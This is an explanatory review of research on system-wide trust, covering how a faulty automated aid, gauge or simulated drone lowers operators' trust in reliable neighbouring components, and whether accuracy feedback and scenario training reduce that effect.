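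- If all 30 errors are false alarms, the aid raises 80 alarms. The operator makes 68 checks in total and finds 24 errors, so the aid appears to be right about 65% of the time.
- If all 30 errors are misses, the aid raises only 20 alarms. The operator makes 32 checks in total and finds 6 errors, so the aid appears to be right about 81% of the time.

Both aids are equally reliable, but the one that raises false alarms looks much worse. An operator who pools the impressions of eight aids will therefore lose almost twice as much trust in the others from false alarms as from misses. If this explanation is right, the difference should shrink or disappear when participants learn the right answer after every case, because they would then also know about every miss.

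Another reason may be that an alarm forces people to choose between acting and ignoring it. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, an experiment in which 88 people did a flight task alongside a signalling system, starts from the proposal that trust affects people's dependence on an aid only when they face an obvious choice and some risk. Silence doesn't present an obvious choice, and an operator who is busy elsewhere may do nothing without having decided to. Repeated false alarms would therefore give people more occasions to think about whether they trust the console.

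The same paper describes research suggesting that false alarms and misses affect separate kinds of trust, with false alarms affecting trust in signals and misses affecting trust in their absence. If the two were fully separate, false alarms from one gauge might make people ignore alarms from the others, but should not make them doubt the others' silence. In the eight-gauge experiment, false alarms reduced both kinds of trust. People seem to have concluded roughly that the whole console was unreliable, not just its alarms.

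People could reach such a conclusion out of irritation, since each false alarm wastes a check and interrupts other work. They could also reach it by assuming that the eight aids share the same software. The gauge results do not distinguish between these explanations.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, a study of imperfect alerting systems, found that a ratio of four false alarms to each miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task, and that systems prone to misses appeared to hurt performance. Designers therefore should not assume that fewer false alarms are worth more misses. On a shared console, whether a few more false alarms are worthwhile depends on how much they reduce trust in the neighbouring systems, which an experiment with a single aid cannot measure.

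### Why the plant and the gauges disagree

The two groups of experiments differ in at least five ways:

| | Pasteurisation plant | Gauges |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's job | Control a process, by hand or automatically | Accept or reject an aid's diagnosis |
| Components | Do different jobs | Do the same job |
| Practice | Several training sessions | One short session |
| Main evidence on whether distrust spreads | Trust ratings | Agreement and other behaviour |
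| Participants | 6 in Muir and Moray's experiment | 36 in Keller and Rice's conference paper |

Practice is the most popular explanation, and the amount of practice differs considerably. Participants in Jieun Lee's first group needed between 8 and 17 training sessions, 9.7 on average, before they could begin the experiment. Lee says a session lasted about three hours. If that applies to the training sessions, the average participant had practised for about 29 hours. A participant in a gauge experiment may finish within an hour, having seen only a few dozen examples of each aid's work.

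In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 people do a tracking task and detect threats with an automated aid. Compliance, reliance and performance all rose as participants gained experience over the four quarters of the experiment. System-wide trust seen in a single session may therefore be an early stage that would pass. But Schuler and Yang's participants had only one aid. With several gauges, someone could come to depend more on all of them without learning to tell the good ones from the bad.

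Long practice did not make Jieun Lee's operators good at diagnosis either, since they confused control errors with display errors. Operators may, however, learn the role of each part better from the plant than from a row of gauges. An operator who has watched cold milk return to the vat knows what the valve does and can tell whether it is working by where the milk goes. The perfect gauge aids differed from the faulty one only in their record of right and wrong answers, so participants had to remember eight such records to trust each aid correctly.

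This makes the difference between the components a serious alternative to practice as an explanation. The pump and the valve do different jobs and fail in different ways, while the gauge aids all do the same job. But this difference explains Lee and Moray's result less well, because their controllers were similar and distrust still did not spread between them. Practice or the freedom to switch between automatic and manual control would explain that result better.

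The independence of the components does little to explain the disagreement. Each gauge aid erred independently of the others. The parts of the plant were more closely connected, since the pump determined how much milk reached the heater and so affected the milk's temperature at the valve. If connected components encouraged people to pool, distrust should have spread more in the plant, yet it spread less. Participants may still have believed that the gauge aids had something in common, because eight aids on one console look like the work of one manufacturer.

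Workload cannot fully explain the disagreement either, since distrust spread even among Rice and Geels's participants, and running the plant by hand took effort. However, the plant's operators had more control over their work, because they could hand the pump over to the automation or take it back when they chose.

The choice of measure may help explain the opposite results. Muir and Moray's evidence on the valve came from what operators said, while the gauge experiments relied mainly on what people did. Participants in the two kinds of study could have had similar trust and still produced opposite results if gauge participants overruled perfect aids that they would have rated highly. In the rebuilt plant, operators ran the pump and the heater, but the valve sorted the milk by itself, so they had no obvious way to show distrust of it through their control actions. Neither body of work clearly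 compares ratings with behaviour for the same reliable component.

The evidence on both sides also has methodological weaknesses. The plant experiment's finding that distrust did not spread to the valve comes from a handful of people. There are more gauge findings, and they all agree, but Rice was an author of every one of them and the tasks were very similar. An unnoticed feature of the task, such as the arrangement of the gauges, could have affected the whole series.

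The evidence suggests that novices who use several similar aids on one console tend to let a faulty one affect how they use the others, even when they have no other work and are given information about each aid. Trained operators of a process with distinct parts can limit their distrust more closely to the faulty part. To find out whether training or the distinctness of the parts explains this difference, an experimenter would have to train people for many hours on identical gauges, or give novices components that do clearly different jobs, and measure both ratings and behaviour in each case.

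### From laboratory consoles to real ones

The perfect aids in these experiments have no real equivalent. Real failures are usually rare, so even a good aid's alarms are unreliable. If an aid catches 95% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of normal cases, and one case in a thousand is a failure, only about 2% of its alarms are genuine. An operator who hesitates over such an alarm may have learned to do so from that aid alone, not from its neighbours. Hesitating over a perfect aid is always a mistake, so these experiments make the pull-down effect easy to see but may exaggerate how often it does harm.

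The errors also come much faster than in real work. An aid that is 70% reliable makes about three errors in ten cases, while one that is 99.9% reliable makes about three in 3,000. A real operator will therefore usually have seen the aid work correctly many times before each failure. This experience could protect trust in the other components, but it could also make the failure more shocking. An hour-long experiment with a frequently faulty gauge cannot show which effect is stronger.

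Unlike the participants, real operators can also report a faulty alarm, disconnect it or ask a colleague whether it always behaves like that. These experiments mostly kept the faulty aid in place, so they provide little evidence of how quickly trust in the other components recovers once someone has repaired or removed the bad one. According to Jieun Lee's summary of Lee and Moray's 1992 plant experiment, trust in the faulty component itself began to recover while the fault continued, but did not return to its earlier level.

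Participants also had less at stake than professional operators. Jieun Lee notes that hers knew the simulation was safe and that their performance would bring no bonus or penalty. Professional operators cannot dismiss small errors so easily. After a failure, they might check everything more, or they might have a stronger reason to find out exactly which component is at fault.

Rice and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that system-wide trust contributed to any particular accident. Their main example is a twin-engine C-212 aircraft that flew into terrain in November 2004. They attribute the crash to a failure to monitor hazards and too much reliance on GPS alarms. System-wide trust could explain that reliance if good instruments elsewhere in the cockpit had led the crew to trust a poor one, but so could overconfidence in the GPS alone.

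## Experiments with four simulated drones

The gauge experiments did not show whether distrust also spreads in work closer to a real operator's job. *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016) reports a test of this at George Mason University with four simulated drones. When one drone was faulty, people rated the other three as less trustworthy, although those three never made a mistake and participants had information about the drones' performance. In the final report to the US Air Force, Shaw describes the same task but emphasises that this information helped participants rate the faulty drone lower than the good ones. Both findings can be true, because the first compares ratings of the good drones with and without a faulty one in the group, while the second compares the faulty drone with the good ones.

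### The simulator and one trial

The experiment used the Research Environment for Supervisory Control of Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicles (RESCHU), a program from MIT. In the original version, described by Nehme (2009) in *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, one person supervises a team of aircraft and underwater vehicles. The operator sends vehicles to areas of interest, steers them around threats, and pans and zooms a camera to find a particular object, such as a car or a swimming pool. Nehme's participants were busiest with five aircraft of the same type, and they scored lower with that team than with three aircraft and two slower underwater vehicles.

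The George Mason version automated both the flying and the labelling, which removed most of this work. Heavy workload is therefore a less likely explanation for system-wide trust here than in the two-gauge experiment, which included a tracking task.

A trial begins when a drone reaches a target and photographs a vehicle. The software's label for the vehicle, such as "enemy", appears in a panel to the left of the map. The student can accept the label immediately or open the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds, and then answers "enemy" or "friendly". Only some students are told whether they were right before they go on to the next target.

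In the original RESCHU, every operator got a message about the accuracy of each answer. Nehme included these messages to imitate what real operators learn from commanders or teammates. In this respect, the students who received feedback had the more realistic task.

### Four groups of students

Shaw reports data from 161 students, each of whom belonged to one of four groups:

| | Students with information | Students without information |
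|---|---|---|
| One drone 70% accurate, three 100% accurate | Informed, one faulty drone | Uninformed, one faulty drone |
| All four drones 100% accurate | Informed, four perfect drones | Uninformed, four perfect drones |

Informed students were told the accuracy rates in advance and got feedback after every response. Because they always got both, the experiment cannot show which one caused the difference.

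Shaw expected one faulty drone to lower trust in all four equally, and expected information to partly undo this by making people rate the faulty drone differently from the good ones. When all four drones were perfect, Shaw expected information to increase trust and reliance. Shaw also predicted the same pattern in accuracy, verification, response time and ratings.

The conference paper and the final report probably describe the same experiment, since the task is the same and Shaw lists the paper among the grant's publications. However, the paper's abstract does not give the number of participants. The paper appeared in September 2016, nine months after the grant began, and the grant ran until 2019, so the 161 students could include people who took part after the paper came out.

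### Accuracy, checking and trust

Shaw presents accuracy and trust ratings as graphs, without giving the values. The final report describes verification only in words and includes neither viewing times nor test statistics for this experiment. The abstract of the conference paper gives the direction of four effects but not their size. Together, the two accounts support the following picture of the groups with a faulty drone:

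| Measure | Uninformed students | Informed students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Lower with the faulty drone than with the good ones | Same pattern, but slightly higher |
| Verification rate | About the same for all four drones | Higher than in a comparison group |
| Viewing time | No result | Longer than in a comparison group |
| Trust ratings | About the same for all four drones | Closer to each drone's reliability, but lower for the good drones than in a comparison group |

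The difference in accuracy between the faulty drone and the good ones is not evidence for or against system-wide trust, because it would appear even if students accepted every label.

The uninformed students opened photographs from all four drones about equally often, so about three-quarters of their checks went to the three drones that were always right.

Shaw plots the results for the two groups with four perfect drones but does not discuss whether information increased trust as predicted. This matters because the size of the pull-down effect depends on those groups.

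### Why the two accounts seem to disagree

Walliser and colleagues report that students who received information and had one inaccurate drone were less accurate, were more likely to check the software's answer, spent more time checking and rated the other drones as less trustworthy. The abstract does not say which group these students were compared with, but it was most likely informed students with four perfect drones. If they had been compared with uninformed students who also had a faulty drone, their lower accuracy would contradict Shaw's report that information slightly raised accuracy.

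To assess the benefit of information, Shaw compares informed and uninformed students who all had a faulty drone. Informed students rated the faulty drone lower than the good ones, while uninformed students rated all four about the same. This shows that information helped students tell the drones apart, but it doesn't show how much trust they lost in the good ones.

Some invented trust ratings show how both accounts can be right:

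| Group | Good drones | Faulty drone |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed, four perfect drones | 85 | n/a |
| Uninformed, one faulty drone | 75 | 75 |
| Informed, four perfect drones | 95 | n/a |
| Informed, one faulty drone | 85 | 65 |

Among informed students, the faulty drone lowers trust in the good drones from 95 to 85, as in the conference paper. Information also creates a 20-point gap in trust between the good drones and the faulty one, as in Shaw's account. But the faulty drone lowers trust in the good drones by ten points with or without information, so in this example information does not reduce the pull-down effect.

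Among students with a faulty drone, those who were informed were slightly more accurate. Shaw takes this as a sign of a weaker pull-down effect, but that does not follow, because information may have raised accuracy just as much in the groups with four perfect drones.

It is also unclear which drones the conference paper's results on accuracy and checking refer to. Walliser and colleagues state that the lower trust ratings concerned drones that were 100% correct, but the other three results may cover all four drones together. If so, they could arise without any distrust of the good drones. A student who accepted every label would average 92.5% across the four drones instead of 100%. A student who correctly opened every photograph from the faulty drone and none from the others would have a verification rate of 25%, up from zero. The clearest evidence of a pull-down effect is therefore the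 fall in trust ratings. Shaw's statement that the effect persisted "especially with regard to performance" suggests that students were also less accurate with the good drones, but the report gives no figures for this.

### Why better ratings might not produce better decisions

Shaw concludes that information helped students towards component-specific trust but did not improve their performance. One possible reason is that accuracy depends on how well students judge photographs, as well as on which ones they open.

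Suppose that students who open a photograph always go by what they see, and that they misjudge the vehicle with probability *e*. If they open a share *v* of a drone's photographs, their accuracy should be:

- with a good drone: 1 − *v* × *e*
- with the faulty drone: 0.7 × (1 − *v*) + *v* × (1 − *e*)

Checking a good drone's photographs can only lower accuracy. Checking the faulty drone's photographs raises it if students misjudge fewer than 30% of photographs. The table compares a student who opens half of each drone's photographs with one who opens all of the faulty drone's photographs and none from the other drones.

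| Share of photographs misjudged | Even checking | Checking only the faulty drone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% correct with the faulty drone, 95% with the good ones | 90% correct with the faulty drone, 100% with the good ones |
| 25% | 72.5% correct with the faulty drone, 87.5% with the good ones | 75% correct with the faulty drone, 100% with the good ones |

If the photographs were hard to judge in 2.5 seconds, even perfect checking would hardly have improved accuracy with the faulty drone. Most of the possible gain would have come from leaving the good drones alone.

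A large change in checking could also raise accuracy only slightly. Suppose information leads the students who misjudge 10% of photographs to open 80% of the faulty drone's photographs and 30% of the others', instead of half from each. Their average accuracy across the four drones rises from about 91% to about 94%. In a small experiment, that could look like almost no improvement, although the students would be checking much more sensibly.

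The final report implies that informed students checked more selectively than uninformed ones, but it does not say by how much.

In a missile-defence game from the same project, Shaw's team presented a partner to 60 participants as either a teammate or a tool. Participants trusted the partner more when it was presented as a teammate, but again they did not perform better. In a follow-up experiment, a formal exercise in setting goals and clarifying roles raised both trust and scores.

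### Mistaken disagreements with good drones

Uninformed students may have rated the drones alike because they could not tell which one was faulty. They learned about errors only by opening photographs, and when they misjudged a photograph, a correct label looked wrong.

Under the same assumptions, a student who misjudges 10% of photographs will disagree with 34% of the faulty drone's labels that they check and 10% of a good drone's. If the student misjudges 25%, the figures are 40% and 25%. In general, the gap between the drones is

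0.3 × (1 − 2*e*)

so it shrinks from 30 points for a perfect judge to 15 points for someone who misjudges a quarter of the photographs. After ten checks of each drone, that person would expect to disagree with the faulty drone four times and with each good drone two or three times. Many people would not notice the difference.

Equal ratings among uninformed students are therefore weak evidence that distrust spread from one drone to the others. Some students may have doubted the good drones because those drones also appeared to make mistakes. The uninformed group with four perfect drones controls for this, since those students would have misjudged photographs just as often. If they trusted their drones more than the other uninformed students trusted the good ones, the faulty drone probably caused the difference.

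This explanation does not work for the informed students, because feedback corrected their misjudgements and they had been told from the start that three drones were always right. The fall in their trust is harder to explain without a pull-down effect, unless they did not believe the accuracy rates or thought the rates could change.

### Sample size and realism

If the 161 students were spread evenly, each group had about 40. A comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.63 standard deviations, which is enough to find a fairly large pull-down effect among informed students.

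The experiment was much less able to show whether information *reduced* the effect. That requires comparing the fall in trust among uninformed students with the fall among informed ones, and all four groups contribute random error. The two falls would have to differ by about 0.89 standard deviations for the same 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about 18 points if trust ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points. Even if information completely removed a pull-down effect of 12 points, the experiment would probably not show a statistically significant reduction.

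*Trustworthy UAV relationships*, by Parnell, Fischer and colleagues, cites the conference paper as evidence for the pull-down effect in a realistic study of multiple drones. That study is more realistic than one with a row of gauges, but its participants were students who did not fly or direct the drones. Parnell and colleagues interviewed six drone operators, who had between 6 and 400 hours of recorded flying, and identified past experience as important to the operators' trust.

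Higher stakes could also change how often people check. In a separate experiment, Shaw gave 30 people $50 each and told each of them they would lose either $10 or $40 if they scored too low. Each participant defended one zone with four drones while an automated teammate defended another zone with four more. People with $40 at risk intervened more in the teammate's zone but did not score significantly higher. Shaw suggests that high stakes may lead operators to rely too little on automation and create unnecessary work for themselves.

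The scoring rules make that conclusion less certain. Participants gained 50 points when the teammate destroyed a high-value enemy in its own zone and 30 points when they destroyed it there themselves. They lost 30 points if it got through. If *p* is the teammate's chance of success and a participant who intervenes always succeeds, intervening pays when

50*p* − 30 × (1 − *p*) < 30

or when *p* is below 0.75. The values for lesser enemies give the same threshold. More enemies got through in the teammate's zone than in the participants' own, so some of the interventions may have been sensible. Shaw does not give the teammate's success rate, which would show whether people were intervening too much.

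The four drones were also the same kind, and Shaw suggests that a mixed group might make it easier to trust each one separately. Kluck and colleagues tested mixed groups in 2018. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2023) returned to possible remedies in *Exploring system wide trust prevalence and mitigation strategies with multiple autonomous agents*.

### Two drones and a collision aid

A more recent experiment found a pull-down effect in participants' behavior as well as in their self-reports. Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, a master's thesis at Old Dominion University, asked participants to monitor two drones flying to goal locations while managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. The experiment compared drone reliabilities of 60% and 90%, and errors that were mostly false alarms with errors that were mostly misses.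 Jackson reports that a low-reliability drone reduced both trust in and use of a perfectly reliable one.

If the perfect drone flew beside a 60% reliable drone in one condition and a 90% reliable drone in the other, Jackson's design is close to the comparison needed to show a pull-down effect. A participant who averaged the two drones' reliabilities would put the pair at 80% or 95%, so trust in the perfect drone should differ by 15 points between conditions, compared with 7.5 points in the George Mason experiment. Jackson's design therefore made any pooling easier to detect.

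The result adds support from outside the groups that ran the gauge experiments and the George Mason study. However, participants had to deal with the collision aid while watching the drones. As in the two-gauge experiment, divided attention may have made it harder to judge each drone separately.

### Attention to three automated displays

If operators trust all their components equally, they may also watch them equally. *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) tested where people look when their displays differ in reliability. Ninety-six participants monitored three automated displays that were right 70%, 85% and 95% of the time, and tried to notice when the automation failed. Everyone worked under both low and high workload while an eye tracker recorded their gaze.

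Participants divided their attention fairly equally between the three displays throughout the experiment. The share of failures they caught was also mostly the same whatever the display's reliability, but they caught fewer failures under high workload.

Dividing attention equally is inefficient in this task. Suppose the three displays handle 100 cases each and make 30, 15 and 5 errors, and a person has time to check 100 of the 300 cases. If they recognise every error they check, they will find about 17 errors by spreading the checks evenly and 30 by checking only the worst display, though they must first discover which display that is.

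Participants also overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. This supports the idea that false alarms spread more distrust than misses did in the eight-gauge experiment because people notice them more often.

Foroughi and colleagues conclude that system-wide trust is people's default when they monitor several automated displays. The eye-tracking results fit this if people look more at automation they trust less. The review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes this as the usual interpretation of eye tracking, but cautions that glances are informative only when trust in the automation is relevant to them. Here the task itself was to look at the displays, so someone who thought the 70% display was much worse might still have scanned all three in turn, out of habit or because each could fail at any moment. Others may never have worked out which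 display was the least reliable.

The experiment does not demonstrate a pull-down effect, because all participants saw the same three reliabilities and no group saw the 95% display alongside two equally reliable ones. Foroughi and colleagues found that people did not direct their attention to the display that most needed it, which is a problem whether or not distrust had spread.

When failures are rare, operators may miss them. Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, had 73 people monitor three search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two errors, one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants identified the miss, while 67% identified the false alarm. Trust fell among people who detected the failures and rose among those who did not.

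Average trust across these participants could therefore change little even if everyone reacted strongly, because the two reactions would partly cancel out. A study of how distrust spreads in nearly perfect systems would need to record which operators noticed each failure, since an unnoticed error gives an operator no reason to doubt the other components.

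## Tests of transparency feedback and scenario training

Operators who watch several automated displays tend to divide their attention equally, even when one display is wrong far more often than the others. Two possible remedies are transparency feedback, which tells operators how accurate each component is, and scenario training, in which they practise on prepared cases where some components fail and others work. In 2016, after finding a pull-down effect with four simulated drones, Walliser and colleagues called for carefully designed cues and training to reduce it. The same team published its work on both remedies in 2023. According to the summary in *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (De Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023), feedback and training together produced the best verification rates and response times.

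### What a successful remedy would change

Operators supervise a mixed set of drones well when they open most of the faulty drone's photographs, open few of the other drones' photographs and accept the good drones' labels quickly. A fall in checking does not by itself show that they are supervising well. The table shows an operator who sees 100 labels from each of four drones and recognises every error in the photographs they open. The faulty drone makes 30 errors and the others make none.

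| Effect of the remedy | Faulty drone's photographs opened | Photographs opened from each good drone | Total checks | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50 | 50 | 200 | 15 |
| Less checking everywhere | 30 | 30 | 120 | 9 |
| More checking everywhere | 80 | 80 | 320 | 24 |
| Selective checking | 90 | 10 | 120 | 27 |

The operator who cuts checking everywhere and the one who checks selectively both open 120 photographs, or 30% of the total, but the selective operator catches three times as many errors. Their average verification rate across the four drones is the same, so experimenters need to report the rate separately for the faulty drone and the good ones. More checking is not necessarily better, since opening 80% of the photographs from every drone takes 320 checks and still catches fewer errors than selective checking. Chen similarly argues that requiring AI agents to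 check one another as much as possible is not a safety policy.

Response times also need to be analyzed separately for good and faulty drones. If each check takes 2.5 seconds and nothing else takes any time, selective checking changes the average decision time per label from 1.25 seconds for both kinds of drone to 0.25 seconds for a good drone and 2.25 seconds for a faulty one. An experimenter who hoped for faster decisions for every drone would wrongly count the increase as a failure.

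A remedy can improve how operators supervise a mixed fleet without removing the pull-down effect. Feedback had this result in the 2023 paper.

A good remedy should also keep working when a different drone becomes faulty. If engineers repair drone 1 and then drone 3's camera gets dirty, operators who have learned only that drone 1 is unreliable will check the wrong drone.

### How feedback should give each drone its own record

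Without feedback, operators learn about a drone only from the photographs they open, and they may misjudge those. Feedback after each decision removes both limits. Because the software has only two possible labels, operators who learn whether their own answer was right also learn whether the drone was right. For example, an operator who overrules a label and learns that the answer was wrong knows that the drone was right.

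The operator then has to match each message to the right drone, remember the four running records and use the right one when the next label arrives. An operator who remembers only that "the software was wrong again" has turned accurate feedback about one drone into an opinion of all four. Giving accuracy rates in advance avoids most of this work, because the operator has to remember only which drone is at 70%.

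Feedback after each decision works quickly when a component is very poor, but much more slowly with more realistic components. A drone that is right 70% of the time has a 97% chance of making at least one error in ten labels. An operator would need to see 59 labels from a drone that is right 95% of the time to have a 95% chance of seeing an error. A drone that is right 99% of the time would have about a 45% chance of making an error in the same number of labels, so a single error would be weak evidence of which drone was worse. As components improve, operators therefore depend more on rates measured beforehand, which may be out of date.

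Immediate feedback also requires someone to know the right answer. The simulator stores each vehicle's identity, but a commander who knew it in the field would not need the operator's decision. Feedback in the field is likely to come for only some targets and hours later, when the operator may no longer remember which drone supplied the label.

Accurate information does not always produce accurate trust. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) treats a person's assessment of a system as a separate process, and holds that people can base their trust on adequate expectations only if that assessment is accurate. In November 2025, Alarcon and Capiola, in *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*, similarly distinguished the cues a machine provides from what the user perceives. They argue that transparency helps to calibrate trust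 only if the information is true, the user can perceive it and the amount is right. A panel of accuracy rates is one such cue, and an operator may not look at it, may not believe it or may remember only that something in the fleet is faulty.

### What feedback changed with four drones

The first experiment in the journal paper by Walliser and colleagues appears to be the 161-student experiment that Shaw described, since the degrees of freedom in its tests match that number. Judging by those degrees of freedom, 80 students were informed about the drones' accuracy and 81 were not, and 80 had four perfect drones while 81 had a faulty one.

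De Visser and colleagues reproduce the detailed results, which fill several gaps in Shaw's account. For informed students with one faulty drone, they were:

| Measure | Faulty drone | Good drones |
|---|---|---|
| Verification rate | Higher than for the good drones | Higher than in the group with four perfect drones |
| Time spent viewing a photograph | Longer than for the good drones | Longer than in the group with four perfect drones |
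| Accuracy | Lower than with the good drones | Not lowered by the faulty drone |
| Trust rating | Much lower than for the good drones | Lower than in the group with four perfect drones |

Informed students could tell the faulty drone from the others and acted on the difference (middle column), but the faulty drone still affected how they treated the good ones (right-hand column). The paper gives the averages only in graphs, so its text does not state how many unnecessary photographs the students opened.

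The paper measures effect sizes with eta squared, which here is the share of variation that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. Among informed students, differences between the drones had an eta squared of 0.44 for trust ratings. Among students with four perfect drones, information raised trust, with an eta squared of 0.45, and lowered the verification rate, with an eta squared of about 0.34.

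The accuracy results differ from Shaw's conclusion that information did not improve performance. Among students with a faulty drone, those who were informed were statistically significantly more accurate than those who were not. The faulty drone lowered accuracy only on its own labels. Students therefore made extra checks and spent extra viewing time on its neighbours, but the analysis shows no sign that they overruled good drones more often because one drone was bad.

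As evidence for the pull-down effect, the paper cites an interaction across all four drones to show that informed students checked the good drones more when a faulty one was present. But the interaction shows only that the difference between the two groups varied from drone to drone, and the faulty drone alone could have caused that. A comparison of just the three good drones would be more convincing. The paper does describe verification rates, viewing times and trust ratings for the good drones as different between the groups, and the three measures agree.

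The analysis of viewing times leaves out nine students, seven of them informed, probably because they opened too few photographs to have a viewing time for every drone. The averages therefore describe only students who were willing to check the photographs.

The text also states that informed students with four perfect drones were "much slower" to review photographs than uninformed ones, which is probably a slip for "much faster". When one drone was faulty, informed students spent longer on the good drones' photographs, while uninformed students spent less time on photographs. If informed students had been slower with perfect drones, a faulty drone would therefore have widened the gap between the groups. But information had an eta squared of 0.39 among students with perfect drones and only 0.23 overall, which suggests that the gap was narrower with a faulty drone.

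### Why only informed students showed the effect

Uninformed students gave the drones similar trust ratings, and checked them about as often, whether or not one was faulty, so there was no significant pull-down effect on either measure. A modest effect could have gone undetected in groups of this size, but there was clearly no large effect for the information to remove.

The likely reason is that information gave trust further to fall. Students who knew that all four drones were perfect could stop checking almost entirely. Students without that knowledge had reason to keep checking even when every drone was perfect, so a faulty drone changed little. These invented verification rates show how that could work:

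| Group | Faulty drone | Each good drone |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed, four perfect drones | n/a | 50% |
| Uninformed, one faulty drone | 50% | 50% |
| Informed, four perfect drones | n/a | 10% |
| Informed, one faulty drone | 60% | 25% |

In this example, the faulty drone raises informed students' checking of the good drones by 15 percentage points and does not change uninformed students' checking. Yet the informed students open half as many of the good drones' photographs as the uninformed students do. For every 100 labels from each drone, the informed students make 135 checks instead of 200 and could catch 18 errors instead of 15.

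The real results point the same way. Uninformed students generally had higher verification rates, but informed students with a faulty drone concentrated their checks on it more than uninformed students did. It is unclear from the written results whether they also opened more of the faulty drone's photographs, and so whether they met that part of the standard for success. Even so, a designer with a faulty drone in the fleet should prefer informed operators. Only informed students showed a pull-down effect, but that effect measures how far they fell short of people with a perfect fleet, which this designer does not have.

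It is harder to explain why informed students checked drones that they had been told were always right. Some may have doubted the figures, and others may have checked out of habit. An operator who has to open some photographs can open the next one with little thought, whereas an operator with four perfect drones never has to open any. Researchers could test the two explanations by looking at the order of each student's checks. Unnecessary checks made out of habit should come mostly just after a check of the faulty drone, while those made out of doubt should be spread more evenly. Habit explains the lower trust ratings less well, since opening a photograph from a perfect drone should only confirm that the drone is right.

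### What training on prepared scenarios adds

Scenario training gives operators experience of failures before an error matters. It has several possible advantages over feedback during the task.

- Trainers can choose the cases. A drone that is right 70% of the time has a 17% chance of making no errors in its first five labels, which could leave an operator with a false first impression. A prepared set of ten cases can contain exactly three errors.
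- Operators can practise the whole response, from noticing which drone sent a label to deciding whether to open the photograph.
- Operators can learn when a component fails as well as how often. If all 30 of a drone's errors came from 40 photographs taken in shadow, an operator who had learned this could catch every error with 40 checks instead of 100.

The choice of practice cases can also mislead operators about how reliable a drone is. Trainers will be tempted to include many failures, because operators learn less per minute from successes. If half the cases are errors, operators may come to expect a drone that is right 70% of the time to be right only half the time. Trainers can reduce this risk by also telling operators the drone's true accuracy, which is one reason to combine training with feedback.

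De Visser and colleagues report that combining feedback with training produced the "most optimal" verification rates and response times. This is the most direct evidence that training can correct system-wide trust, but we cannot judge how well it worked from their brief summary, which omits a description of the training, the number of participants, and any figures for the comparison. They also do not report the effect of training without feedback, so training could have helped by itself or only by making the accuracy rates easier to use.

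"Most optimal" could also describe several patterns. The journal paper treats unnecessary checks of perfect drones as a worse outcome, so fewer of them would count as an improvement. But if checks of the faulty drone fell equally, operators would have become less careful without becoming better calibrated. The summary mentions neither accuracy nor trust ratings for the combined remedy, and either could help rule this out. If operators caught more of the faulty drone's errors and checked the perfect drones less, that would be convincing evidence of better calibration.

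Research on people using a single automated aid supports the idea that experiencing its failures changes their behaviour. For *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. They measured how much of the relevant information participants gathered before following the aid's advice. Participants who had experienced failures of the aid during training checked its advice more thoroughly, but the training did not eliminate insufficient checking.

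In that experiment, more checking helped because people trusted one imperfect aid too readily. With four drones, the same lesson could do harm, because an operator who learns that "automation fails, so look for yourself" may open every photograph, which the training should prevent. Training for several components therefore has to show one drone failing while others succeed under the same conditions. It should also vary which drone fails, so that operators learn how to find the faulty one.

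A fair test would compare four groups supervising a mixed fleet, given feedback, training, both or neither. Comparing them with matching groups whose drones all worked perfectly would show how much of the pull-down effect remained. The groups without scenario training would need equal practice time, because any benefit of training might otherwise come from extra time with the simulator. Repeating the task a few weeks later, with a different faulty drone, would show whether operators had learned a lasting skill.

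### Transparency and scenarios as a way to certify trust

Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017) include the same two methods in their proposal for approving military autonomous systems, *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*. Engineers cannot test every situation that such a system may meet, because the software is too large and a system that learns or makes its own decisions may not respond to the same input in the same way each time. Current certification also relies heavily on a human pilot to deal with whatever the tests missed. Lyons and colleagues argue that if this continues, the armed forces will lose much of the benefit of autonomy.

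Lyons and colleagues borrow the terms verification and validation from engineering. Verification normally means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does its job in use. They would use transparency to verify that a system deserves trust. Designers, testers and users would learn about its goals, its intentions towards people, its awareness of the situation, its limits, how it reaches its conclusions and how it works in a team. Lyons and colleagues would then validate that trust by observing whether the system keeps to its stated principles in scenarios of varying difficulty.

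This is much broader than the feedback in the drone experiment, which covered only accuracy. Information about a drone's limits could help an operator keep distrust of that drone from spreading to the others. An operator who learns that drone 1 has a damaged lens has a reason to keep trusting the other drones, whereas one who learns only that drone 1 is right 70% of the time can't tell whether the others might develop the same fault. Lyons and colleagues cite, among other evidence, studies in which explaining why an aid might fail, or stating how reliable it was, affected how well people calibrated their trust.

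In this proposal, scenarios test the machine as well as train the operator. A certifier could watch an operator supervise one drone through many scenarios and find that the operator's trust matched the drone's reliability. The four-drone experiment suggests that this match might not hold once the same drone flies beside a faulty one. Lyons and colleagues describe a similar problem in software testing, where engineers usually test each component in isolation and rely on later tests to reveal how components interact. To certify an operator's trust in a drone for use in a fleet, a certifier would need scenarios in which a different drone fails.

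The article is a proposal and reports no experiment showing that operators certified in this way would make better decisions. It also considers a person partnered with only one autonomous system at a time, so it does not address how much information a person could use about several.

### From one aid to several

Shaw cites an experiment by Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2007) in which feedback on performance helped people with a single aid make fewer poor decisions about when to use automation. A person with one aid has two records to compare, the aid's and their own, whereas a person supervising four drones has five, and each label requires comparing a different pair. People supervising several drones would probably also respond to accurate records, but the experiment doesn't show that they would keep the records separate.

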